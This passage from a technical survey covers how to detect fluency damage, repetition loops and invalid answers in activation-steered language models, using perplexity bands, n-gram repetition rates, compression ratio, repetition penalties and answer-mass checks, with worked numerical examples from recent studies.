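Among the measures that need little compute, the type-token ratio best matched judged fluency, with a correlation of 0.81. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. SmolLM3, steered towards carrots with Linear AcT, repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Written once, that sentence has 6 different words out of 10, a ratio of 0.6. Written ten times, it has 6 out of 100, or 0.06. The sentence about the sock has 12 out of 13, or 0.92.

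The ratio works here because repetition was the main way these texts failed. Shuffling the words of a good paragraph makes it unreadable but leaves the ratio unchanged, and a reply that stops after four different words gets a perfect 1. The ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because words like "the" recur, so the texts compared should be of similar length. The judge's instructions probably raised the correlation too, because they included repetition as an example of text that deserves a 0 for fluency. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio is sensitive enough for steering methods that do subtler damage.

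### What a correlation of zero leaves open

The correlation doesn't show that a filter on single replies is useless. Macocco and colleagues computed it over 48 averages, one for each combination of model and method, and each fluency average covered all 60 concepts. They conclude that perplexity may be suitable for comparing models but is less reliable for individual texts. The correlation is closer to a test of how well perplexity compares models, and the evidence about individual texts is a handful of examples.

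Mixing models may also have hidden a relationship. The instruction-tuned models wrote fluent text with relatively high perplexity, because their replies were shorter and had a richer vocabulary. Steered base models often produced loops with low perplexity. These differences push the correlation up, and any garbled text pushes it down, so the two effects could cancel out. A researcher testing several strengths of one vector on one model doesn't have this problem.

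A rank correlation also misses a relationship that changes direction. Suppose five texts have perplexities of 2, 6, 15, 60 and 900, and fluency scores of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0. The rank correlation is zero, even though choosing the text with the middle perplexity would always find the most fluent one in this set.

### One wrong token in a long text

Perplexity averages over tokens, so a single bad token can go unnoticed, as it can with average divergence. In the four-token example, "carburettor" raised perplexity from 3.2 to 17.8. In a 200-token reply whose other tokens have the same average, it raises perplexity only from 3.16 to 3.29.

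Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved a version of this for a transformer that must copy a string of 0s and 1s. Suppose it copies a certain long string correctly and with high confidence. One bit is a smaller share of the input as the string's length N grows, and an earlier theorem shows that changing that bit then barely affects the model's predictions. So if the string is long enough, the model writes the original bit instead of the changed one. The copy is wrong, but the error's contribution to the average shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the log-perplexity of the changed string approaches that of the original.

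They tested this on Gemma 3 4B with strings of zeros and the same strings ending in a 1. As the strings grew, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the log-perplexities of the two kinds of string moved closer together. The results were noisy, partly because Gemma sometimes predicted an early end to the string.

In this task, perplexity is computed on the correct string, so it rises when the model gives the right bit a low probability. A filter computes perplexity on the text the model wrote. If the same model does the scoring, the wrong bit gets a high probability and adds almost nothing to the perplexity. A wrong digit or answer letter can pass the filter in the same way.

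The paper's main concern is choosing between models, which matters for steering because each strength in effect creates a different model. Perplexity on reference text rewards accuracy but heavily penalises confident errors. In the paper's simplified case, a model always gives its preferred answer probability c and is right with frequency a, so its log-perplexity is

−a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

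A model that is right 90 per cent of the time with 99 per cent confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.47, while one that is right 85 per cent of the time with 85 per cent confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.42. The less accurate model has the lower, and therefore better, score.

Veličković and colleagues also saved versions of a small transformer as it learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. On strings as long as those in training, the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy was −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, eight times the training maximum, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities. The paper didn't test steering, but steering also takes a model outside its usual conditions, so the lowest perplexity may not identify the best steering strength.

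### An average that falls and then soars

Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, measured perplexity over a full range of strengths. The method changes the logits rather than the activations. Ahmed built n-gram tables from *Don Quixote*, news headlines and scientific abstracts, then added their log probabilities, multiplied by λ, to the logits of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters). The model continued 20 prompts for 256 tokens each with greedy decoding, and Ahmed scored the results with the unmodified model.

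With the *Don Quixote* tables, average perplexity fell from 43.4 at λ = 0 to 21.1 at λ = 0.1. It passed 1,500 at λ = 0.8 and reached about 2,500 at the highest values of λ. Ahmed interprets the early fall as an improvement in fluency and the later rise as collapse.

The published samples for one prompt make that interpretation doubtful. Fluent text from the unmodified model scored 1.9. At λ = 0.4, the model kept returning to the rain and sun on the narrator's skin, and the text scored 1.4. At λ = 0.6, a character repeated "You're welcome", and the text scored 1.7. A fall in perplexity can therefore mean that the model has started to loop, so someone has to read the texts before 21.1 can count as evidence of better writing.

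None of these samples scored near the averages, which probably depend on very few texts. If 19 of the 20 unmodified texts scored 2, a single text at 830 would bring the average to 43.4, and a change in that text alone could halve it. Ahmed's other figures suggest a similar skew. When the n-gram model built from scientific abstracts scored the unmodified texts, the standard deviation was about three times the mean, which with 20 texts implies that one or two accounted for most of the total. Averaging log-perplexity before taking the exponential is more stable, and gives 2.7 in the hypothetical example.

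The study is weaker evidence about style control. Log probabilities are never positive, so the formula as Ahmed states it lowers the logits of tokens found in the tables for the current context and leaves all other logits unchanged. This would push the model away from the target style, which fits the finding that the share of token pairs also found in *Don Quixote* fell from 0.478 to 0.141 as λ grew. The perplexity scores still describe the generated texts, regardless of the method's effect on style. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was no better a warning of collapse, since its average over steps never exceeded about 0.064 bits out of a possible 1.

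### Setting a better limit

Repetitive text has very low perplexity and garbled text has very high perplexity, so a filter can set both a lower and an upper limit. The researcher generates and scores a few hundred unsteered replies, then rejects any steered reply outside the range that covers, say, the middle 95 per cent of those scores. The unsteered replies should match the steered ones in length and decoding method, because short texts tend to have higher perplexity and greedy decoding produces more predictable text than sampling.

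None of these studies tested a band, and their examples suggest that the lower limit would be hard to set. In Macocco and colleagues' table, the carrot loop's score differs by only 0.86 from those of two good sentences. Ahmed's sample at λ = 0.8, which keeps repeating that Jane's husband is speaking, scored 2.1, the same as a fluent sample at λ = 0.2. A band would catch some loops, but a direct check for repetition would still be necessary.

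Normal perplexity differs between prompts, so comparing each steered reply with unsteered replies to the same prompt reduces errors. An unsteered list of capital cities might have a perplexity of 2, and an unsteered poem 30. A fixed limit of 20 would reject the poem even without steering, but accept a list that steering had damaged so badly that its perplexity rose to 15. The ratio of steered to unsteered perplexity is 7.5 for that list, but only 1.1 for a poem that went from 30 to 33. Several unsteered replies per prompt are better than one because they show how much perplexity varies by chance.

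For some tasks, the unsteered reply to the same prompt is the wrong baseline. Michaelov and colleagues steered eight models to finish a short story in a different language from its opening, using English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese. The perplexity of an unsteered English ending can't be used to judge the perplexity of a Hindi one, so they took their baseline from unsteered models working entirely in the target language. They accepted an ending if its n-gram log-perplexity was no more than two standard deviations above the baseline mean.

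If the baseline scores follow a bell curve, this limit rejects about 2 per cent of unsteered endings. The more the baseline scores vary, the more damage the limit permits. With a mean log-perplexity of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit is 6, which allows perplexity to rise from a typical 148 to 403. With a standard deviation of 1, perplexity can rise to 1,097. There is no lower limit, so a loop of common words can pass.

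Michaelov and colleagues combine perplexity with two other checks. An ending counts as a success only if a classifier also identifies it as being in the right language and its meaning is closer to the story's plausible ending than to an implausible one. They measure closeness with a model that turns sentences into vectors. The language check catches fluent text in the wrong language, which the n-gram score might miss. The meaning check is weaker protection against nonsense, since a meaningless sentence would be closer to the plausible ending about half the time by chance.

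### Gibberish classifiers

A gibberish classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to separate nonsense from ordinary text. It can learn to reject predictable loops and accept unusual sentences if its training examples include them. It is likely to miss kinds of nonsense those examples don't cover.

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, report a gibberish rate alongside other measures of fluency. Their system presents several moral viewpoints on a question by steering a Llama model towards one value at a time, such as honour or fairness, and having a second model combine the resulting comments. Zheng and colleagues compared three steering methods. The first uses a classifier direction and adjusts the strength for each input, the second uses the main direction of variation among differences between paired examples, and the third uses a difference of means.

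| Steering method | Average length | Repetition | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, adjusted strength | 131.1 | 17.3% | 0.7% |
| Main direction of variation | 103.6 | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| Difference of means | 43.1 | 15.3% | 11.9% |

The method with the least gibberish has the most repetition, so the gibberish check evidently missed much of the repetition. The difference-of-means comments are also only about a third as long as the classifier method's, which could mean that generation stopped early. Neither perplexity nor a gibberish rate would detect that.

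Zheng and colleagues also report that steering raised average perplexity from 13.98 to 16.05, and conclude that the damage is minimal. The average can't establish this, because loops lower it and nonsense raises it. If 80 replies in 100 score 14, 17 are loops that score 3, and 3 are nonsense that scores 145, the average is also about 16. The separate rates are more informative, but Zheng and colleagues don't explain how they detected gibberish or name the model that scored perplexity, so other researchers can't apply the same test. Across the methods, the gibberish rate ranged from zero for spirituality to 11.8 per cent for truthfulness, so a low overall rate doesn't show that every steering vector is safe.

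## Detecting and preventing repetition

Loops often pass a perplexity filter because repeated text is easy to predict. Each repeat also makes the next one more probable, which keeps the loop going. Researchers can count the repeats in finished replies and discard the worst cases, or change the token scores during generation to make loops less likely. Either way, they have to distinguish loops from text that should repeat, such as code or a song.

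### Why a loop keeps going

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, which introduced nucleus sampling, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that repetition reinforces itself, because a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. This held for the vast majority of the phrases they tested, regardless of length, and even for randomly sampled ones.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect in a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text. They fed it a sentence repeated 100 times and recorded the probability of each token in each copy. More than 90 per cent of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first, even when the "sentence" was a string of random tokens. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. They rose faster and ended higher for sentences that were more probable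 at the start, which are the kind greedy decoding tends to produce. In one sample, the model began describing a lunar crater and then repeated a single sentence about its location.

It is less clear why models learn this. Only about 0.02 per cent of the Wikipedia text consists of sentences repeated back to back, so the model had few loops to imitate. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learns a shortcut, predicting that whatever followed "I love" last time will probably follow it again. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) points to the training data instead, because repetition in training text correlated strongly with repetition in generated text across five datasets. Both explanations could be true, with the data determining how strongly a model learns to copy.

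The effect also occurs in larger models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), ten copies of a sentence significantly raised its probability in every model tested, including one with 30 billion parameters, and a single repeated token was enough to start the feedback. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a direct test on models that listen and speak at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple" into conversations where it hadn't occurred, and the more often they inserted it, the more often the model said it over the next 20 seconds.

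Sampling weakens the feedback because it sometimes picks a token that breaks the pattern, as *Penalty Decoding* (2023) confirms. It helps mostly at the start of a loop, before the repeated tokens become very probable. If each token in a ten-token loop has a probability of 0.7, the chance of leaving the loop before completing another round is 97 per cent, but it falls to 10 per cent if each token has a probability of 0.99.

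*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) introduced an early remedy, a training loss that lowers the probability of tokens already in the text. The loss adds −log(1 − p) for each earlier token that isn't the correct next one, where p is the token's predicted probability (*Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, 2021). A wrong repeat with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01. A second version samples continuations from the model and penalises tokens inside repeated n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens).

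Xu and colleagues object that this penalises necessary repeats too. Their own method trains the model on artificial loops to give each copy of a sentence a lower probability than the copy before. It reduced repetition without raising perplexity. But people often choose steering to avoid retraining, so they need a guard that doesn't require it.

### The Repeat Curse study

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, looked for sparse-autoencoder features that cause repetition in GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the models prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer contributed to predicting another "Jack" rather than "Jackson". In the layers that contributed most, they amplified one feature at a time while the model answered questions. They classed a feature as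 a repetition feature if the resulting answers scored at least 0.4 on a measure of repeated words, where 0 means no word recurs.

They then amplified or deactivated all the repetition features in a layer together. These are the repeat scores for layer 24 of the Llama model.

| Intervention | Questions asking for lists | Simple factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Other features amplified | 0.29 | 0.20 |
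| Repetition features amplified | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Repetition features deactivated | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The rise to 0.62 is partly a result of selection, because Yao and colleagues chose these features for raising the score on questions from the same datasets. Deactivating the features gives better evidence, since the selection did not guarantee that this would lower the score. Deactivation made a clear difference only on the list questions, where the model repeated itself more to begin with. The remaining 0.19 need not come from loops, because the measure also counts ordinary words like "the".

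Yao and colleagues cite perplexity as evidence that deactivation does not harm the model's performance. But in five of their nine combinations of model and dataset, perplexity was higher than under greedy decoding with no intervention. For GPT-2 on list questions, it rose from 8.70 to 23.14. Because loops lower perplexity, removing them could raise it even if the text improved, so these figures don't show whether deactivation harms performance.

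### Why steering sets loops off

The Repeat Curse study shows that some steering directions cause repetition, since amplifying a feature is a form of activation steering. Repetition also grows with steering strength. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steers models away from toxicity and towards fear or sadness, repetition rose sharply once the strength passed the chosen setting.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that at very large steering strengths, the logits depend only on the steering vector. The same token then has the highest score at every step, so greedy decoding repeats it forever.

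The explanations for repetition at ordinary steering strengths are conjecture. One idea in *A Coin Flip Per Token* is that the activations drift outside the range the later layers normally handle. Another is that steering suppresses the most likely continuations and the model repeats itself instead. The Repeat Curse study suggests a third possibility, that vectors for sentiment or tone happen to point partly along repetition features. Yao and colleagues didn't test for this overlap, but a researcher could remove that part of a vector and check whether loops become rarer at the same strength.

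Overlap probably isn't the only cause of repetition. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that write by gradually refining a whole passage. Steering them against a repetition direction reduced repetition up to a point, but steering too strongly brought it back. The comparison with models that write one token at a time is loose, but the result suggests that too much steering can cause repetition even when the direction opposes it.

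### Counting repeated n-grams

The usual n-gram repetition rate is

1 − (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

Ignoring punctuation, "The sea is calm. The sea is calm. The sea is calm." has 12 words, 4 of them distinct, so its unigram (single-word) repetition rate is 1 − 4/12 = 0.67. It has 11 two-word sequences, of which 4 are distinct ("the sea", "sea is", "is calm" and "calm the"), so the 2-gram rate is 1 − 4/11 = 0.64. The 3-gram rate is 1 − 4/10 = 0.60, and the 4-gram rate is 1 − 4/9 = 0.56.

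The unigram rate is one minus the type-token ratio from the previous section, so it rises as a text gets longer. Longer n-grams rarely recur by accident. N-gram diversity combines several lengths by multiplying the share of distinct n-grams at each length. For 2-, 3- and 4-grams, the loop's diversity is 4/11 × 4/10 × 4/9, or about 0.06, where 1 would mean no repeats.

In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a filter from these measures. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B towards a verb tense, such as past or future, or an aspect, as in "is driving" or "has driven". They counted an output as degenerate if it had no verb or failed at least one of the limits in the table's first row. The table's other rows show three texts measured by words.

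| Text | Unigram rate | 2-gram rate | 4-gram rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | below 0.25 | below 0.3 | below 0.2 | above 0.5 |
| "The sea is calm", three times | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| First verse of "Row, Row, Row Your Boat" | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.77 |
| A steered sentence about a vegetarian | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.85 |

The last row shows one of the study's examples of steering towards the present tense. It is a fluent 21-word sentence, but it exceeds the unigram limit because "a" appears three times and four other words appear twice. The limit is strict even for single sentences, and much ordinary paragraph-length prose would exceed it.

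The other limits can instead miss a loop at the end of a long reply. Suppose a reply has 200 good words with no repeated 2-grams and then says "The sea is calm" ten times. Over the whole reply, the 2-gram rate is 0.15, the 4-gram rate is 0.14 and diversity is 0.63, all within the limits. Over the last 40 words, the 4-gram rate is 0.89. Measuring the end of a reply separately would catch many loops that an average over the whole text misses.

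Klerings and colleagues also put the filter into their main score:

efficacy = (outputs with the intended tense or aspect that aren't degenerate) / (all outputs)

If 80 of 100 outputs have the intended tense but 20 of those 80 are degenerate, steering success is 80 per cent, while efficacy, which doesn't count degenerate outputs as successes, is 60 per cent. Klerings and colleagues chose the layer and strength with the highest efficacy, so producing the right tense in degenerate text didn't improve a setting's score. When they asked the models for a random sentence, efficacy for tense reached 94 per cent in Llama and 96 per cent in Qwen, but efficacy for aspect reached only 66 and 51 per cent respectively.

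In tests of steered models, switching from greedy decoding to nucleus sampling had no consistent effect on efficacy or on the number of degenerate outputs, so sampling alone doesn't reliably prevent the damage from steering.

Like the type-token ratio, these measures do not capture meaning. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) treats diversity, which measures lexical repetition, as one aspect of text quality alongside perplexity and similarity to the prompt.

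### Compression ratio

Compression programs such as gzip replace a repeated passage with a short pointer to its earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size. "The sea is calm." repeated 100 times is about 1,700 bytes and compresses to about 50, a ratio of roughly 34. Typical English prose of that length has a ratio of around 2.

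The measure doesn't require choosing n in advance, and it detects a repeated paragraph as easily as a repeated word. It works poorly on very short texts because the compressed file has a fixed overhead. With only three copies of the sentence, the ratio is about 1.3. Comparisons of ratios should therefore use texts of about the same length.

### Lowering the scores of repeated tokens

A repetition penalty acts during generation by lowering the logit z of every token that has already appeared. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula, with a penalty factor θ above 1:

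- z becomes z / θ if z is positive;
- z becomes z × θ if z is negative.

Dividing a positive logit by the penalty θ moves it towards zero, and multiplying a negative logit by θ moves it further below zero, so both make the token less likely. The guide incorrectly describes both as moving the logit towards zero. Typical values of θ are 1.1 to 1.3. At 1.2, a logit of 8 falls to 6.67, which cuts the token's odds against an unpenalised token by a factor of 3.8. At 1.45, it falls to 5.52 and the factor is 12.

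The same θ can have very different effects in different models. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but a repeated token that had a logit of 8 is now penalized at 18. At θ = 1.45, the penalty then cuts that token's probability relative to an unpenalized token by a factor of about 267 instead of 12. Steering can also change the size of the logits, so a penalty tuned on the unsteered model may be stronger or weaker once steering is on.

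The repetition penalty doesn't grow with the number of repeats, whereas a frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a token's logit for each earlier use. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount only once. Suppose the output is already in a loop, the loop's next token has a logit of 8 and a probability of 0.99, and none of its competitors has appeared before. A repetition penalty of 1.45 lowers the probability only to 0.89, so greedy decoding stays in the loop. A frequency penalty of 0.5 per use lowers it to 0.40 after ten uses, but it also lowers the logit of "the" by the same amount after ten uses in a good paragraph.

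Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, report that reasoning models using the standard frequency and repetition penalties produced degenerate repetition at rates that reached 4 per cent or more. Their alternative uses the matching method of compression programs to penalise tokens that would make the text highly compressible. With it, they saw no degenerate repetition, even under greedy decoding. They didn't develop the method for steered models, which may be more prone to looping.

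An n-gram ban prevents the decoder from repeating any sequence of n tokens, however probable the repeat is. If the text already contains "the sea is calm" and the model has just written "the sea is" again, a 4-gram ban sets the logit of "calm" to minus infinity, so the decoder has to choose another token.

### When a guard does damage

A ban on repeated 4-grams may not stop the model from looping. The model could still write "The sea is calm. The sea is quiet. The sea is still. The sea is flat." The ban guarantees a 4-gram repetition rate of zero, but the unigram rate of 0.56 and the 2-gram rate of 0.40 still reveal the loop. A strong penalty on single tokens can hide even those signs by forcing a new word at each step.

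In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) used an unusually strong repetition penalty of 1.45 to suppress loops caused by steering. They steered Llama 3 70B towards joy or anger while prompting it with "Write one sentence." They sampled at a temperature of 0.95 from at most the 30 most likely tokens, with a nucleus limit of 0.85. Automatic filters then screened the sentences for length, tokenisation faults and near-duplicates, and three people rated 80 of them.

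The joyful sentences averaged 8.45 for coherence on a scale from 1 to 10, and the angry ones averaged 2.43. Under the simpler of the two steering methods, only 46 per cent of the words in the angry sentences appeared in an English word list, and many of those were expletives. Choi and Weber suspect that steering pushed the activations into unfamiliar regions.

The repetition penalty may also have shaped the breakdown. If steering concentrates probability on a few expletives and the penalty lowers each one after its first use, less likely tokens become more probable. This could produce a string of different non-words instead of a loop, which a repetition filter would miss. Choi and Weber report no run without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown. The joyful sentences show that a penalty of 1.45 alone doesn't ruin one sentence, though so short a text has few repeated tokens to penalize.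 Because the penalty could hide loops, researchers choosing a steering strength learn more if they first measure repetition with it off.

A guard can also spoil text that needs to repeat. Xu and colleagues give names, set phrases and proverbs as examples. If a program defines a variable called "total", a strong penalty makes "total" less likely on every later line, and the model may instead write "sum", which the program never defined. A numbered list reuses the same punctuation and line breaks, and a song needs its chorus. If each word is one token, a 3-gram ban allows a report to mention "the United Nations" only once. One of Klerings and colleagues' tasks required the model to copy a sentence from its prompt. A penalty that also covered the prompt would have lowered the score of nearly every correct token.

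Mathematical working also contains repetition. *HAPO* (2025) trains models to reason concisely and tests an added penalty for repeated 3-grams. The penalty made answers shorter, but accuracy fell by a further 5 per cent or so on one set of problems and by 8 and 9 per cent on two others. The researchers suspect that the penalty was too strong. It applied to the training reward, not the logits, so the figures don't carry over to decoding, but they show that correct solutions can contain repeated phrases.

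### Sameness across many replies

A set of replies can be repetitive even if no single reply is, and a filter that checks one reply at a time can't detect this kind of repetition. Klerings and colleagues give three examples of Llama steered towards the present tense, each from a slightly different request for a sentence. All three sentences introduce a 25-year-old, who in two of them is a student at an American university. Without steering, the same requests produced two sentences about the sun and one about background checks for employees.

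Near-identical replies don't matter to someone who reads only one, but another model can learn little from a dataset of them. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. They steered two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to produce examples of faults such as sycophancy and unfaithfulness to a source, which they needed to train detectors of those faults.

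One study measured diversity within each reply by how long its vocabulary stays varied, and diversity across the whole set by the compression ratio of all the replies together and the share of distinct n-grams. As steering strength rose, diversity across the set, judged by compression ratio, fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept, with correlations as strong as −0.93. Diversity within replies fell less, and hardly changed for two of the four concepts, so checking replies one by one would have missed most of the loss.

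Both set-level measures depend on reply length, which complicates the result because replies mostly got shorter with steering in the 7B model and longer in the 32B model. Deshpande and colleagues cut longer replies down to the median length of their set, but they say this only partly solves the problem.

They then trained detectors on replies from the 7B model, steered at every layer. In 29 of 112 runs, the detector trained on steered data outperformed the one trained on data from prompting. The harmonic mean of steering success and coherence poorly predicted which settings would work. For unfaithfulness, its correlation with detector performance was −0.05. Including n-gram diversity in the mean raised this correlation to 0.27, and raised the one for sycophancy from 0.38 to 0.43. Each correlation was calculated from only 28 settings, so the improvement could be due to chance, although the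 correlation was positive for every concept once the mean included diversity.

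## Checking that the output contains a valid answer

A reply can pass a perplexity filter and a repetition check and still contain no usable answer. This matters most when a study measures steering by the model's choice between fixed options, because common scores compare the options only with each other. The missing check for a forced choice is the sum of the options' probabilities, while a written reply needs several checks.

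### Answer mass

Answer mass is the total probability a model gives to the permitted answers at the position where the answer should appear. For a yes-or-no question, it is P(Yes) + P(No). A common score for such questions is the log-odds, log[P(Yes) / P(No)], which is positive when "Yes" is more likely than "No". Because the log-odds depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, it can be high even when answer mass is close to zero.

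| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| P(Yes) | 0.60 | 0.004 |
| P(No) | 0.35 | 0.012 |
| Log-odds (nats) | 0.54 | −1.10 |
| Answer mass | 0.95 | 0.016 |

The log-odds fall by about 1.6 nats and change sign, so a researcher who used only this score would record a flip from "Yes" to "No". But 98.4 per cent of the probability is now on other tokens, so only about 12 in 1,000 sampled replies would begin with "No" and 4 with "Yes". The log-odds don't reflect this because they depend only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which stays the same when both are divided by the same number.

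A divergence limit at the answer position would detect this case, since total variation distance is at least 0.93. Answer mass is simpler to compute because it needs no unsteered run, but it measures only whether the model answers. If steering moved "Yes" from 0.60 to 0.35 and "No" from 0.35 to 0.60, answer mass would stay at 0.95.

Low answer mass can also have a harmless cause. A tokeniser usually has separate tokens for "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" with a leading space, so if the researcher counts only "Yes", answer mass seems to fall when the model switches to one of the others. High answer mass can also mislead, because the token "No" may be the start of "No idea".

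### What AntiPaSTO's Pmass measures

Clark reports a figure called Pmass for AntiPaSTO, his method for steering towards honesty or dishonesty, but the paper describes it in two ways that don't match. The formula in the main text is

pmass = Σ |P(y at strength α) − P(y at strength 0)|

which is the amount of probability that steering moves. The description of the results column and the appendix on metrics instead call it the minimum probability mass at the two steering endpoints, −1 and +1. In the invented case, the formula gives 0.93 over the two answers, which looks like very effective steering. Answer mass is 0.016, which looks like collapse.

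The published values fit answer mass much better. On Gemma-3-1B, a simple arithmetic steering vector flipped no answers, yet its Pmass is 0.99. A vector that moved nearly all the probability at both endpoints would be very unlikely to leave every answer the same. *Guided CoT Evaluation*, a script Clark published under the name wassname, also defines pmass as P(Yes) + P(No). That script is separate from the paper's code, so it supports this reading but doesn't prove it. If this reading is right, a low Pmass means that probability has gone to tokens other than "Yes" and "No", and the paper is wrong to say that lower values indicate a weaker steering effect.

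Pmass also enters Steering F1, the paper's main score, through the factor

(min(pmass at +1, pmass at −1) / pmass of the reference)²

If the reference is the unsteered model, the main-text formula would make the denominator zero, which is another reason to prefer answer mass. Because of the squaring, losing half the answer mass cuts the score to a quarter.

The factor changed few of Clark's results. Of the 15 models and training stages he steered with AntiPaSTO, 11 had a Pmass of at least 0.98, and the lowest was 0.84, for Qwen3-14B. The simple vector barely affected that model's answers and gave a Pmass of 1.00, so the unsteered value was probably close to 1, in which case the factor would cut the score by about 29 per cent. The same reasoning gives a cut of about 8 per cent for Gemma-3-1B. Gemma-3-270M had a Pmass of only 0.90 with AntiPaSTO, but it had 0.89 with the simple vector, so it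 probably put about a tenth of its probability outside the valid answers before steering.

A factor based on average answer mass can also be too weak when only the flipped questions have low answer mass. Suppose steering changes 100 questions out of 1,000, each like the invented case, with a flipped sign and an answer mass of 0.016. The other 900 stay at 0.95. Average answer mass falls from 0.95 to 0.86, and the squared ratio is 0.81, so the score keeps about four-fifths of its value although every flip is spurious. Not counting flips on questions with low answer mass would avoid this.

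wassname's script does check each question separately. It adds up the probabilities of several spellings of each answer and, when the total is below 0.5, can issue a warning that lists the three most likely tokens. Seeing those tokens helps a researcher distinguish an unexpected spelling from nonsense. The threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since up to half of sampled replies could begin with something other than an answer without triggering the warning.

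### Who writes the answer line?

Answer mass also depends on how much of the reply the researcher supplies. In the standard approach that wassname describes, the researcher gives the model a prefix such as "My choice:" and reads the probabilities of the next token. The steered model may complete that line with high answer mass even if it wouldn't have written the line unaided.

The script offers a compromise between this and parsing free text, which wassname calls fragile. The model first reasons for a fixed number of tokens (32 in the written description) while the intervention is active. The script then appends "I should answer now", closes the reasoning and reads the answer probabilities. The reasoning can therefore affect the choice, but forcing it to end also produces an answer from a model that might never have stopped reasoning, so the script records whether the model closed its reasoning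 and began the answer itself.

In an informal observation without published figures, wassname reports that the resulting log-odds usually have the same sign as those from the prefix alone and are similar in size, but vary more. Agreement would also be least informative for very short reasoning, because the text has little chance to diverge before the script reads the answer.

### Checking a written answer

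When the model writes the whole reply, the checks work best in a fixed order. A reply that fails one check often fails later ones too, so recording the first failure shows what went wrong. Suppose a question asks which planet is the largest, with the options (A) Mars, (B) Jupiter and (C) Venus. The reply must be in English and end with "Answer:" and a letter.

| Check | An invented reply that fails it |
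|---|---|
| The output ends properly | "Jupiter is the largest, with a diameter about eleven times" |
| A parser finds exactly one answer | "Answer: B. On reflection, Answer: A" |
| The format is legal | "Jupiter is the largest. Answer: J" |
| The language is right | "Jupiter ist der größte Planet. Answer: B" |
| The answer addresses the question | "Saturn's rings are mostly ice. Answer: B" |

A program can check whether the output ended because the model generated its end-of-text token or because it reached the maximum length. Output that reaches the maximum may be looping, or the limit may just be too short, so it should be compared with output from the unsteered model under the same limit. An end-of-text token doesn't guarantee a complete answer, because in truncation collapse the model generates it too soon.

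The parser needs a pattern strict enough to avoid accidental matches. A case-insensitive search for the letter A will match the article "a", and a search for "no" will match the start of "note". A reply that repeats the instruction "answer Yes or No" contains both answers. If the parser finds two different answers, taking the last one is defensible when the model has corrected itself, but the researcher should choose that rule before seeing the results.

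A valid answer is one of the permitted options in the required form. A lenient parser might accept "(b)" or the option's text, such as "Jupiter", where a strict one accepts only "B". Running both on the same replies shows how much of a drop in accuracy comes from formatting. Both should also be run on the unsteered replies, since the unsteered model may break the format too.

*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) checks for unwanted foreign characters by identifying each character's writing system. This catches Chinese characters in an English reply but would miss the German reply in the table, because German and English share an alphabet. A language classifier, like the one Michaelov and colleagues used for their story endings, can catch the German reply. It needs a sentence or two of text, so its input has to include the explanation, not just the answer letter.

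Relevance is the hardest to check automatically, and Castillo and colleagues' judge was too lenient on it. For multiple-choice questions, a researcher can ask the question again with the options in a different order. If Jupiter moves from B to C and the model still answers B, its choice of letter probably didn't depend on the question. One repeat proves little, but repeating this for a few hundred questions would show whether steering had simply made one letter more likely.

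### Valid answers that are wrong

None of these checks tests whether the answer is correct. For the planet question, "Answer: A" is valid but wrong, while "Jupiter, obviously" is correct but can't be read by a strict parser. Someone who confuses validity with correctness may take a high rate of valid answers as evidence that the model has kept its knowledge, or take a broken format as evidence that it has lost it.

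Clark's results show that valid answers can still be wrong. With AntiPaSTO, Gemma-3-12B had a Pmass of 1.00, so it gave practically all its probability to "Yes" and "No". Yet steering flipped 67.9 per cent of its answers to the control questions, which should have stayed the same. In an example run on OLMo-3-7B-Think, the average log-odds in favour of the correct answer to mathematics questions were 0.1 nats without steering, −0.3 at strength −1 and 0.7 at strength +1. The Pmass reported for that model is also 1.00.

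Steering can also improve the target measure while lowering accuracy. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* describes a feature labelled "Neutrality and impartiality" that lowered both a model's overall bias score and its accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions that test for social bias.

### How invalid answers change a score

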